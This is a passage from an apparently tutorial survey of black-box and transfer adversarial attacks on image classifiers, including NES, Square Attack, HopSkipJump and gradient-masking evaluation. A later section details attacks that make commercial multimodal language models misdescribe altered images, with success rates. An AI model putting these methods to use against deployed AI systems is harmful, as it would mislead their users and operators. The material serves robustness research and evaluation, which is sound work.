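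Suppose the attacker draws the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) for the image (0.7, 0.6). The score changes at a rate of 7 along the first and −1 along the second. The average of 7 · (1, 1) and −1 · (1, −1) is (3, 4), the exact gradient. If the attacker had drawn only (1, −1), the estimate would be (−1, 1), which has the wrong sign for a.

Two directions are enough for two pixels, but an attacker can test only a small fraction of the directions in a photograph. On average, n random directions that are perpendicular to one another capture n/d of the gradient's squared length, where d is the number of pixel values. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries for each estimate, one pair for each of 25 directions, so for Inception v3 the fraction is 25/268,203. The estimate is then almost at right angles to the true gradient, with a cosine of about 0.01. An attacker needs twice as many queries to get the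 same accuracy on an image with twice as many pixel values.

The attack still works because the random errors of successive steps partly cancel, while the small components along the gradient add up. With random target classes and an L-infinity budget of 0.05, it succeeded on 99.2 per cent of 1,000 ImageNet images, with a median of 11,550 queries. Ilyas and colleagues say it needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks, but they did not compare it directly with ZOO. Part of the saving comes from allowing larger changes to the image. A change of 0.05 in every value of an Inception image has an L2 norm of 26, whereas ZOO's changes averaged 1.2 in the untargeted test.

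Some services return scores for only the most likely classes, so the target class may not be among those returned for the original image. In that case, Ilyas and colleagues start from a photograph of the target class. They alternately move it closer to the original image and raise the target class's score, keeping that class in the returned list throughout. This method made Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, label a picture of skiers as "dog" within a budget of 0.1.

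### Random search: the Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search and does not estimate a gradient. In the L-infinity version, the attacker first adds vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour value by +ε or −ε. In each later round, the attacker picks a square at a random position and sets the change inside it to +ε or −ε, with one random sign per colour channel. The attacker then queries the model with the result and keeps it only if the true class's lead over the next-best class has shrunk. The squares first cover 5 per cent of the image and become smaller on a fixed schedule.

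In the two-pixel example with a budget of 0.15, the first try might be (0.85, 0.45), which the attacker keeps because its score of 0.85 is below the original 1.0. Reversing the change to a gives (0.55, 0.45), which scores −0.05 and succeeds. Every try uses the whole budget because the best change within an L-infinity limit usually lies at a corner of the permitted box, as with FGSM.

Squares work well because the first layer of a convolutional network applies small filters to neighbouring pixels, and a solid square completely fills more filter windows than the same number of scattered pixels. On ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet network, scattered changes with independent signs took 401 queries on average, compared with 73 for squares with one sign per channel. On VGG-16, an older network, the median was one query, so the initial stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images.

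The input dimension d still matters in theory. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove convergence for a variant that gives every pixel value an independent sign, and the guaranteed overlap between a random square of fixed size and the gradient falls in proportion to 1/d. Measured query counts are low because the squares suit the networks under attack, an advantage the proof does not capture.

The Square Attack also gets around gradient masking, because it only checks whether the score has improved. Mądry and colleagues had trained an MNIST network to resist L-infinity attacks. When Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it with an L2 budget of 2.5, PGD with 100 restarts reduced its accuracy to 36.0 per cent, while a single run of the Square Attack reduced it to 2.4 per cent.

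### Binary search to the decision boundary

With label-only access, a small change to a correctly classified image usually returns the same label, so the attacker can't tell which changes help. Ilyas and colleagues instead estimated a score from labels by adding slight noise to 50 copies of an image and counting how many the model assigned to the target class. Each score therefore took 50 queries, and the median number of queries per image rose to 2.7 million. At Clarifai's price, that would cost about $6,500 per image, compared with less than $30 for the attack with full score access.

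An attack needs fewer queries if it works directly on the decision boundary, where small changes alter the label. The attacker needs one image that the model already misclassifies, however distorted. This can be random noise for an untargeted attack, or any photograph of the target class for a targeted one. The line from this image to the original must cross the boundary, and a binary search finds the crossing.

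In the two-pixel example, (0, 0.6) is negative and the original (0.7, 0.6) is positive. Keeping b at 0.6, the attacker queries the midpoint of the interval and replaces the endpoint that has the same label:

| Query | Value of a | Label | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3500 | negative | 0.3500 and 0.7000 |
| 2 | 0.5250 | positive | 0.3500 and 0.5250 |
| 3 | 0.4375 | positive | 0.3500 and 0.4375 |
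| 4 | 0.3938 | positive | 0.3500 and 0.3938 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 0.3671 | positive | 0.3664 and 0.3671 |

The true crossing is at a = 1.1/3 = 0.367. Ten halvings reduce the interval from 0.7 to 0.0007, and ten more would reduce it to less than a millionth. The number of queries depends on the precision, not directly on the number of pixels. The attacker keeps the negative end, (0.3664, 0.6), as a boundary point. This point is 0.334 from the original, but the nearest point on the boundary is only 0.2 away, so the attacker next moves along the boundary towards the original.

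### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, use a random walk to find a misclassified image close to the original. The attacker starts from a misclassified image and takes a random step that keeps the distance to the original the same, then a small step towards the original. If the model still misclassifies the result, the attacker continues from there. Otherwise the attacker discards it and tries another direction.

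The attacker adjusts both step lengths during the walk. Close up, a smooth boundary looks flat, so about half of the sideways steps from it should stay on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary's curvature, and the attacker shortens them. The attacker also shortens the step towards the original image when it fails too often, and the walk ends when this step is almost zero.

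On three ImageNet networks, the final L2 changes were only 12 to 24 per cent larger than DeepFool's, and smaller than those of the Carlini-Wagner attack with its default settings. The Bethge Lab, which developed the attack, reports that the walk also succeeds against defensive distillation. That defence only masks gradients, which a label-only attacker does not use.

But the Boundary Attack wastes queries. It discards the result of any step that ends on the correctly classified side, even though that result gives some information about where the boundary lies.

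### HopSkipJump: a normal from labels

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use both kinds of answer to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it. Each round has three steps:

1. Binary-search between the current misclassified image and the original, and keep a boundary point on the misclassified side.
2. Query B points a very short distance from the boundary point, in random directions, and estimate the normal from their labels.
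3. Move from the boundary point along the normal, deeper into the misclassified region. In round t, first try the current distance to the original divided by √t, and halve the step until the model misclassifies the result.

The next binary search, again towards the original, usually ends closer to it. The estimate in the second step is

normal ≈ (1/B) · Σ φᵢuᵢ

where uᵢ is a random direction of length 1, and φᵢ is +1 if the model misclassifies the point in that direction and −1 if it does not. Directions that lead to the correct class therefore count in reverse. Components parallel to the boundary cancel on average, and the component across it remains. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright also subtract the average of the φᵢ from each one, which reduces the noise when most of the points lie on the same side.

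At the boundary point (0.3664, 0.6), suppose the random directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, −0.8). The first two lead to positive images and the third to a negative one. Averaging (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (0.6, −0.8) gives the estimate (−0.13, −0.60), which is 24 degrees from the true normal. A step of length 0.334 in this direction reaches (0.29, 0.27). The next binary search ends at (0.539, 0.471), which is 0.206 from the original. This one round, with three random directions, has removed nearly all of the excess distance.

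In a photograph, the random points have to lie very close to the boundary point, because a curved boundary looks flat only over short distances. The boundary point must then be even closer to the true boundary, or nearly all of the random points will have the same label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright therefore use a binary search precise enough to take about 26 halvings for a 224 × 224 colour image. Most of the queries still go into estimating the normal, which takes 100 random points in the first round and a number that grows with √t in round t.

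The accuracy of the estimate depends on dimension in much the same way as with scores. For q random directions at right angles to one another, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, calculate the average squared cosine between the estimated and true directions as

(1/d) · [1 + (2/π)(q − 1)]

For a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, an estimate from 100 labels is about 89 degrees from the true normal. Bringing the angle down to 45 degrees would take about 118,000 labels. With q exact score differences and d image values, the squared cosine of the angle would be q/d, so a label at the boundary is worth roughly 64 per cent as much as a score difference. The larger disadvantage of label-only access is that labels carry this information only at the boundary, so the attacker has to start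 with a badly distorted image and then reduce the distortion.

### Queries and budgets on ImageNet

The original experiments used different goals, norms and networks, so the rows below are not a ranking. The Boundary Attack figure comes from Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, who ran both label-only attacks on the same 100 images. They report the median distance after a fixed number of queries, so half of the images were within that distance.

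| Attack | Access | Goal and network | Change | Success | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, 2017 | scores | any error, Inception v3 | L2 1.20 on average | 88.9% | up to 384,000 |
| NES, 2018 | scores | random target, Inception v3 | L-infinity ≤ 0.05 | 99.2% | 11,550 (median) |
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | top label and its score | random target, Inception v3 | L-infinity ≤ 0.05 | 93.6% | 49,624 (median) |
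| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | label | random target, Inception v3 | L-infinity ≤ 0.05 | 90% | 2.7 million (median) |
| Square Attack, 2019 | scores | any error, Inception v3 | L-infinity ≤ 0.05 | 99.7% | 197 (average) |
| Square Attack, 2019 | scores | any error, ResNet-50 | L-infinity ≤ 0.05 | 100% | 73 (average) |
| Boundary Attack, 2017 | label | any error, ResNet-50 | L2 ≤ 2.71 | 50% | 20,000 |
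| HopSkipJump, 2019 | label | any error, ResNet-50 | L2 ≤ 0.84 | 50% | 20,000 |
| HopSkipJump, 2019 | label | random target, ResNet-50 | L2 ≤ 10.95 | 50% | 20,000 |

The closest comparison between score-based and label-only attacks is on ResNet-50, with any misclassification counted as a success. The Square Attack, which uses scores, needed a median of 11 queries with an L-infinity budget of 0.05. HopSkipJump, which uses only labels, reached a median L-infinity distance of 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.007 after 20,000.

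Targeted label-only attacks were much weaker than untargeted ones. With 10,000 to 15,000 queries, untargeted HopSkipJump produced changes about as small as those of targeted white-box attacks, but the targeted version's changes were still larger after 25,000 queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suggest that starting from an arbitrary photograph of the target class can trap the search in a poor local minimum.

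### Label-only attacks since HopSkipJump

Many later attacks search over directions instead of images. Along each direction from the original image, the label first changes at some distance, and the attacker looks for the direction where that distance is shortest. Measuring the distance exactly takes a full binary search, but comparing two directions can take a single query. The attacker takes the distance already measured for the current direction and moves the original image that far along a slightly different one. If the model misclassifies the result, the new direction is at least as good. *ADBA* (2024) compares directions at an approximate distance, so it doesn't need to locate the boundary precisely along either one.

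Xu and colleagues add momentum to this search. Their attack, ARS-OPT, estimates the gradient slightly ahead of the current point, in the direction of earlier steps. They report that it and a variant guided by surrogate models need fewer queries than 13 earlier attacks. The tests covered CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, including one based on CLIP, a network trained on captioned images. They also prove, under standard assumptions, that the remaining error falls with the square of the number of steps. Within each step, however, the gradient estimate from a fixed number of labels still gets worse as d grows.

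*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate the signs of the gradient, and *GuidedRay* (2026) looks for better search directions for targeted attacks.

### What the attacker learns about the target

A label-only attack on the two-pixel classifier reveals the whole decision boundary. The two boundary points from the example, (0.367, 0.6) and (0.539, 0.471), determine the line 3a + 4b = 3.5. An attacker who also knows the label on one side of the line can predict every label, but still can't recover the scores, because 3a + 4b − 3.5 and 6a + 8b − 7 give the same labels.

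An attacker learns far less about a deep network. In 20,000 queries on a 224 × 224 colour image, HopSkipJump completes about 40 rounds, which yield about 40 boundary points in a space of 150,528 dimensions, each with a rough estimate of the normal. Even in the last rounds, which use more than 600 labels per estimate, the formula gives an angle of about 87 degrees between the estimated and true normals. All the points also lie on the path towards one image, so they reveal almost nothing about how the network classifies other images. To copy the model, an attacker can reuse such points as training data, but would need them from many different images. Score-based attacks provide similarly local information, because they record the scores of many slightly altered versions of one photograph.

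## Why an attack on one model works on another

An attacker who can't see a model's weights or send it thousands of queries can make an adversarial example on a different model, then submit it to the target. This other model, called the surrogate, supplies the gradients and can be, for instance, a public ImageNet network or a copy the attacker has trained on the target's outputs. An adversarial example transfers if the target also misclassifies it.

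### Untargeted and targeted transfer

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on one model that also fool another, but researchers calculate it in different ways. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, review and re-test more than a hundred transfer attacks. For untargeted attacks, they count every altered image that the target model mislabels, which can include images it would have mislabeled even without the alteration.

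For one of the targets, a network trained on adversarial examples, the transfer rate probably consists mostly of ordinary errors, because it barely rose when the attack improved. A plain iterated attack had a transfer rate of 39.7 per cent on this network, and adding momentum raised it only to 40.6 per cent. On an ordinary network, adding momentum raised the rate from 36.5 to 57.9 per cent.

Untargeted attacks transfer much more easily than targeted ones. An ImageNet photograph has 999 wrong labels, so a change that pushes the image away from its true class can fool two models even if they disagree about what it now shows. A targeted attack transfers only if the second model also gives the label the attacker chose. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found that untargeted examples transferred readily, while targeted examples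 made with the methods of the time almost never kept their target label on another model.

The gap between untargeted and targeted transfer is still large for simple attacks. Wang and colleagues used an attack that combines several surrogates against four vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. The untargeted version fooled them on 32 to 68 per cent of images, while the targeted version produced the chosen class on less than 1 per cent.

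### Similar gradients and shared directions

Suppose the attacker wants to fool the two-pixel classifier but has a surrogate with the score 5a − 2.5, which ignores b. Both models give the image (0.7, 0.6) a score of 1.0. The smallest L2 change that brings the surrogate to its boundary is (−0.2, 0), but this lowers the target's score only to 0.4, so the target's label stays positive. The attacker has to lengthen the change to 0.33 to reach the target's boundary. Transfer attacks therefore normally use the whole perturbation budget instead of stopping at the surrogate's boundary as DeepFool does.

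The angle between the two gradients determines how much of the attack's effect carries over. If the attacker takes a step of L2 length ε along the surrogate's gradient, the linear approximation gives

increase in the target's loss ≈ ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where g is the gradient of the target's loss and θ is the angle between the two loss gradients. A white-box attacker has cos θ = 1. In the example, the cosine is 0.6, so the surrogate's direction is 60 per cent as effective as the best one. If the gradients are at right angles, a small step has almost no effect on the target.

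To explain why attacks transfer, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, measured the size of the target's gradient, its alignment with the surrogate's gradient, and how much the surrogate's loss varies when the training sample changes. Their experiments included simpler and more complex classifiers of handwritten digits and Android malware. Targets with larger gradients were easier to attack. Simpler surrogates, trained not to fit every detail of the data, generally produced examples that transferred better.

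The formula describes a small step in one direction. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) instead asked how many directions lead to an error. For a two-class linear classifier whose boundary is at distance D from the image, at most (ε/D)² mutually perpendicular directions can reach the boundary within an L2 budget of ε. The image (0.7, 0.6) is 0.2 from the target's boundary. With a budget of 0.283, the perpendicular changes (−0.28, −0.04) and (0.04, −0.28) both reach it. Twenty-five such directions would require a budget five times the distance to the boundary and an image with at least 25 pixel values.

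Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues estimated that a model's adversarial examples span a continuous region of about 25 dimensions, and that two models share a significant part of this region. The more dimensions each model's region has, the more likely the two regions are to overlap. They also measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries and found them close together, even in directions not chosen using an attack. However, they constructed cases in which adversarial examples do not transfer, which shows that transfer is not inevitable.

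Both accounts describe similarities between trained models but do not fully explain what causes them. One proposed cause is that models trained on similar data learn the same predictive but fragile patterns, known as non-robust features.

### Techniques that raise the transfer rate

The common techniques can all be understood as ways to find a direction that depends less on the details of one surrogate. The table gives untargeted transfer rates, in per cent, from tests by Wang and colleagues on 1,000 photographs. The L-infinity budget was 16/255, and the surrogate was ResNet-50 in every row except the last. VGG-16 and Inception v3 are convolutional networks like ResNet-50, while ViT and Swin are vision transformers.

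| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Iterated FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| Momentum, random resizing (DIM) | 98.7 | 71.0 | 57.1 | 27.5 | 45.3 |
| Momentum, intermediate layer (FIA) | 98.0 | 71.2 | 40.2 | 12.6 | 33.1 |
| Momentum, intermediate layer (BFA) | 98.4 | 94.1 | 84.8 | 52.7 | 82.3 |
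| Random transformations and perturbations (OPS) | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 |
| Momentum, four surrogates | 99.4 | surrogate | surrogate | 32.2 | 65.3 |

Iterated FGSM fools the surrogate, ResNet-50, twice as often as single-step FGSM does, but it transfers less well to all four other networks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the repeated steps adapt the image to details of ResNet-50 that other networks do not share.

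**Momentum** reduces this overfitting by keeping a running total of past gradients:

mₙ₊₁ = μ · mₙ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

The attacker then steps along the sign of m instead of the sign of the latest gradient. The factor μ sets how slowly old gradients fade, and dividing by ‖∇L‖₁, the sum of the absolute values, keeps any one gradient from dominating the total. Suppose the scaled gradient at one pixel is 0.3, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.1 over four steps. The plain method moves the pixel up, down, up and down, so it ends where it began. With μ = 1, the running total is 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, so the pixel moves up four times. These fluctuations probably come from small irregularities in the surrogate's loss, while the persistent part of the gradient is more likely to appear in another network.

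Several later attacks average the gradient over points near the current image, for a similar reason. Others search for a flat maximum, where the loss stays high around the altered image. If the target's loss surface is slightly shifted from the surrogate's, an example on a broad plateau is more likely to remain adversarial than one on a narrow peak. MEF, one of these attacks, had the highest average success rate among those that change only how the gradient is computed or used, with 95.3 per cent on VGG-16 and 68.4 per cent on ViT. Smoothing the surrogate itself can also help. AWT, which adjusts the surrogate's weights to do this, reached 60.0 per cent on ViT, compared with 14.5 per cent for momentum alone. This fits the finding of Demontis, Melis and colleagues about simpler surrogates.

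**Random input transformations** adapt expectation over transformations to differences between models instead of cameras. DIM randomly resizes the image and pads it to a fixed size before each gradient computation, so the perturbation can't depend on exact pixel positions. Later methods change the image more, for example by cutting it into blocks, then shuffling and rotating them. The choice of transformation matters. TIM, which smooths the gradient to imitate shifted copies of the image, did no better than momentum alone on VGG-16, but raised the rate from 13.3 to 32.3 per cent on a defence that cleans images with a generative model before classifying them.

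**Intermediate-layer objectives** replace the usual loss with one that disrupts the surrogate's internal features. Earlier layers detect patterns that other networks may also use, while the last layers turn these features into the surrogate's own class scores. FIA estimates which features matter by averaging their gradients over randomly masked copies of the image, then suppresses those that support the true class. Compared with momentum alone, it raised the transfer rate by 13 points for VGG-16 but lowered it slightly for ViT, so the features it found may be specific to convolutional networks. BFA, which tries to separate the surrogate's own features from those that other models share, transferred much better to both.

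An attacker can use an **ensemble of surrogates** to look for a change that fools several models at once. Wang and colleagues credit Liu, Chen and colleagues with the first such attack, which averaged the models' predicted probabilities. Later versions average logits or losses. Suppose the attacker of the two-pixel classifier adds a second surrogate with the score 5b − 2. Each surrogate ignores one pixel, and their gradients, (5, 0) and (0, 5), have cosines of 0.6 and 0.8 with the target's gradient. The average of the two gradients, (2.5, 2.5), uses both pixels and has a cosine of 0.99.

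Liu, Chen and colleagues used ensembles to make a large proportion of targeted examples transfer with their target labels, and reported that they were the first to do so. Variety among the surrogates matters as well as their number. The ensemble of four convolutional networks in the table fools ViT far less often than OPS does with a single surrogate. Wang and colleagues also find that "ghost" ensembles, made of random variants of a single network, tend to do worse than other ensembles, which they attribute to a lack of diversity.

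### How uneven tests inflated the gains

Papers usually report that a new transfer attack outperforms earlier ones. When Wang and colleagues re-ran the attacks under the same conditions for their review, many of these improvements disappeared. VMI-FGSM, a 2021 method that combines momentum with gradients from nearby points, had an average success rate of 52.7 per cent over 13 models and defences. Of the 21 attacks listed after it among the review's gradient methods, 10 had a lower average, and one of those, AI-FGTM, did worse than plain momentum.

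The review identifies several ways in which unfair comparisons arise:

- Papers leave out strong earlier methods, or compare an attack that transforms the input only with attacks that do not. The two can be combined, so such a comparison says little about the new idea.
- Some attacks compute many gradients at each step, while the method they are compared with computes one. The success rate alone does not show this difference in cost.
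- Some researchers test images with fractional pixel values that an ordinary image file cannot store. Rounding may weaken the attack.
- The target may have outdated weights. Newer versions of the standard ResNet models are harder to fool because their developers trained them with more varied images.

The review's averages can also mislead, because they include success on the surrogate. The four-network ensemble averages 66.8 per cent, but 52.2 per cent without the four surrogates. Some of the review's conclusions also do not match its results. It recommends weighting surrogates adaptively rather than equally and names four methods as better, but three of the four have a lower overall average than the equally weighted ensemble. It also says that transformation attacks designed for targeted use generally outperform untargeted ones, but the best targeted average in its results, 56.6 per cent,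 belongs to L2T, which it lists as untargeted.

### Attacks on models that describe images

Multimodal language models accept an image and answer in text. An image encoder converts the picture into vectors, which the language model processes together with the user's question. The attacker can't see the encoder of a proprietary model, but can attack open ones and rely on transfer. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, give the general form of such an attack:

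maximise (1/M) · Σ sim(Eᵢ(x + δ), Eᵢ(z)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, δ is the change, and z is a second picture showing the scene the attacker wants the model to describe. Each of the M surrogate encoders Eᵢ turns a picture into a vector, and sim measures how similar two vectors are. This is a targeted attack on an ensemble, with z in place of a target class.

The usual definition of success does not work here because the model has no fixed list of labels and can describe a picture correctly in many ways. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask the target model to describe both the altered picture and the picture of the chosen scene. Another language model then rates how similar the two descriptions are in meaning, from 0 to 1. The attack counts as successful if the rating is above 0.5.

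This criterion is stricter than misclassification in that a wrong description is not enough. If an attack is meant to make a model describe a picture of a butterfly as a man asleep among cats, and the model describes a bowl of fruit, the attack has failed. The criterion is also looser in one way, because the judge is instructed to ignore minor differences. One altered picture of a toy fire engine was supposed to show geese on water, and several models described geese beside a colourful dock or boat. Gemini 3.1 described a "surreal, composite image" with a duck in it. An attack can therefore count as successful even if the description includes parts of the original picture or says that the image is odd.

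Nie and colleagues altered pictures with an attack called O-Attack, using three open versions of CLIP as surrogates and a budget of 16/255. They did not query the target models while making the pictures. The attack succeeded in 77.1 per cent of cases on average across ten commercial models, compared with 36.2 per cent for M-Attack, a 2025 method that used the same surrogates. M-Attack-V2, the strongest earlier method, reached 65.5 per cent with four surrogates. O-Attack's rates ranged from 62.3 per cent on MiMo V2.5 to 85.7 per cent on a Grok model, with 77.2 per cent on GPT-5.4 and 81.6 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its rate on Gemini Flash-Lite was 80.9 per cent, which may not hold for larger Gemini models.

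The perturbation budget of 16/255 is twice the 8/255 common in tests of image classifiers. On six of the ten models, the average success rate fell from 81.4 per cent at 16/255 to 67.3 per cent at 12/255 and 47.7 per cent at 8/255. M-Attack reached only 12.2 per cent at 8/255.

O-Attack uses several of the techniques that help against classifiers. It averages over random crops, randomly switches off parts of the surrogates, and penalises changes that work on some surrogates but not on others. It also matches features from several late layers, whereas earlier attacks relied on the last layer. Nie and colleagues chose these layers after comparing how different networks represent the same 1,000 captioned photographs. Some late layers of the largest CLIP model resembled those of InternVL-3.5, an open multimodal model, more closely than the two models' final layers resembled each other. Nie and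 colleagues acknowledge that such similarity does not by itself guarantee transfer. Using only one surrogate reduced average success on the six models from 81.4 to 60.0 per cent.

A test with factual questions is closer to ordinary misclassification, because each question has accepted answers. The six models averaged 60.7 per cent accuracy on questions about unaltered pictures and 16.1 per cent after the attack. More reasoning did not reliably help. O-Attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 64 per cent of cases without reasoning and 70 per cent with high reasoning effort.

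Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, report success rates of 93 per cent on GPT-5, 81 per cent on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.6, again without querying the targets. They used eight surrogates, 100 pairs of pictures and the same 16/255 budget. But they counted any rating of 0.3 or more as a success, and the judge's instructions in the O-Attack study describe 0.3 to 0.5 as "related but not highly similar". When they instead checked for three keywords from the chosen scene, only 19 per cent of GPT-5's descriptions contained or implied all three. In a check of the judge, people agreed with its verdict on 93.7 per cent of 300 samples.

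The lower threshold does not explain all the differences between the two studies. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, M-Attack succeeded in 9 per cent of cases in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's study but 42.8 per cent in Nie and colleagues' study, even though Nie and colleagues required a higher rating to count a success. The studies used different surrogate ensembles and numbers of pictures, and neither isolates the cause. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare even when the attack, target and budget are nominally the same.

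Shahgir and colleagues tested attacks on newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They trained a network called SPARK to produce an initial perturbation, which an existing attack then refines. On these three models, starting from SPARK's output instead of random noise raised the success rate of PRAFAttack, the strongest attack they tested, by 4.4 percentage points. The attack also needed far fewer steps. In their main tests on open models, PRAFAttack succeeded in 63.4 per cent of cases after 50 steps from SPARK's output, compared with 61.6 per cent after 300 steps from a random start.

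## How robustness is measured and what the best classifiers reach

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly when a specified attack alters them within a set limit. If a network labels 93 of 100 images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 20 of those, its robust accuracy is 73 per cent. Images that the network mislabels without an attack also count as failures, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy.

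### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

A classifier is robust at an image x if it gives the correct label to every image within ε of x. A single error among those images proves that it is not robust at x. An attack tries only a small number of them, however, so it can miss errors that a better attack would find. Measured robustness can therefore only fall as attacks improve, and true robustness is no higher than the lowest measurement so far.

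At (0.7, 0.6) on the two-pixel classifier, for example, an attacker who only tried raising one pixel and lowering the other by 0.15 would miss the error that lowering both causes.

*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, shows the same effect on 50 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255. A network published in 2019 labels 46 of them correctly before any attack. Ordinary PGD leaves 29 correct. A version of PGD that tunes its own step size leaves 27, and a further run with a different loss leaves 26. The measured robust accuracy therefore falls from 58 to 52 per cent for the same network.

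Only a proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. RobustBench reports that one small network on its leaderboard is provably robust on 32.24 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images and still classifies 32.64 per cent correctly under attack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. But the network classifies only 44.73 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and most networks on the leaderboard have no such proof.

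### Gradient masking and BPDA

Defensive distillation looked robust because it hid the gradient, and many later defences had the same flaw. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that most of them depended on gradient masking. They distinguished three causes:

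- **Shattered gradients** come from a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from random choices at test time, for example a random crop, so that each backward pass gives a different answer.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long computations, such as a defence that runs an optimisation loop to clean the image before classifying it.

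An attacker deals with randomness by averaging the gradient over many draws, as in expectation over transformations. For shattered gradients, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defence unchanged in the forward pass, but in the backward pass replaces the step that shatters the gradient with a smooth function that approximates it. If that step is meant to leave the image looking much the same, the simplest replacement is the identity function, which passes the gradient through unchanged.

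Suppose someone defends the two-pixel classifier by rounding each pixel to the nearest 0.1. The image (0.7, 0.6) still scores 1.0, but a tiny change to either pixel now has no effect on the score. The gradient is therefore (0, 0), FGSM leaves the image unchanged, and the classifier would appear completely robust in an evaluation that used only FGSM. With BPDA, the attacker treats the rounding as the identity and recovers the gradient (3, 4). Subtracting 0.16 from each pixel gives (0.54, 0.44), which the defence rounds to (0.5, 0.4), and the score falls to −0.4. The rounding increases the smallest successful L-infinity budget from 0.143 to just over 0.15.

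The approximate gradient is slightly wrong but usually points in a useful direction, so the attack still works, though it may need more steps. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also listed symptoms that should make a researcher suspicious: a single-step attack beats an iterated one, an attack without gradients beats one with them, or the success rate stays below 100 per cent even when the attacker may change the image without limit. The MNIST network on which the Square Attack did far better than PGD under an L2 budget shows the second symptom.

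### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. After 2018, most researchers who proposed a defence knew they should test it against one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences published at leading conferences, nearly all of which came with some kind of adaptive evaluation, and broke all of them. No single method worked for every defence, and the successful attacks were often simpler than those the defenders had tried. The defenders' usual mistake was to build a complicated attack with many terms in its loss, fail to optimise it, and take the failure as evidence of robustness.

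One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the image alter which activations survive, so the loss becomes jagged and its gradient misleading. According to RobustBench, AutoAttack leaves a network using this defence with 18.50 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Thirty restarts of the Square Attack and one of a PGD variant lower this to 7.40 per cent. The adaptive attack reduced robust accuracy to 0.16 per cent, though on a different network.

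Transferred adversarial examples can also expose a masked gradient. A defence called Stable Neural ODE, which adds a block to an existing network, has a robust accuracy of 71.28 per cent under AutoAttack. When evaluators also tested it on adversarial examples made on the original network, the figure fell to 64.20 per cent, below the original network's own 66.56 per cent. The added block had made the gradient harder to follow without making the network more robust.

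Papers that break defences usually break several at once. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) cite papers that broke eight, nine, ten and thirteen defences, and count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis found ineffective. A claim of robustness therefore deserves little confidence until independent researchers have attacked the defence.

### AutoAttack and AttackBench

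Adaptive attacks take a lot of time, and two experts may evaluate the same defence differently. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, proposed a fixed procedure, AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with the same settings for every model:

- **APGD-CE** is PGD on the usual cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It begins with large steps. When progress stalls, it halves the step and continues from the best image so far.
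- **APGD-DLR** uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Like DeepFool, it treats the decision boundary as flat near the current image, but it keeps pulling the search back towards the original.
- **The Square Attack** uses only scores, so masked gradients do not affect it.

The DLR loss is

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

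where z_y is the logit of the correct class. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. If a defence multiplies all the logits by 100, the loss is −200/400, which is again −0.5. The saturation that stopped attacks on defensive distillation has no effect on it. The ratio needs at least three classes, so it can't be used on the two-pixel classifier.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein combine the attacks for two reasons. In their tests, individual attacks failed badly on some classifiers, but at least one of the others always worked well. Two attacks that leave the same robust accuracy may also succeed on different images, so together they can find more errors than either does alone.

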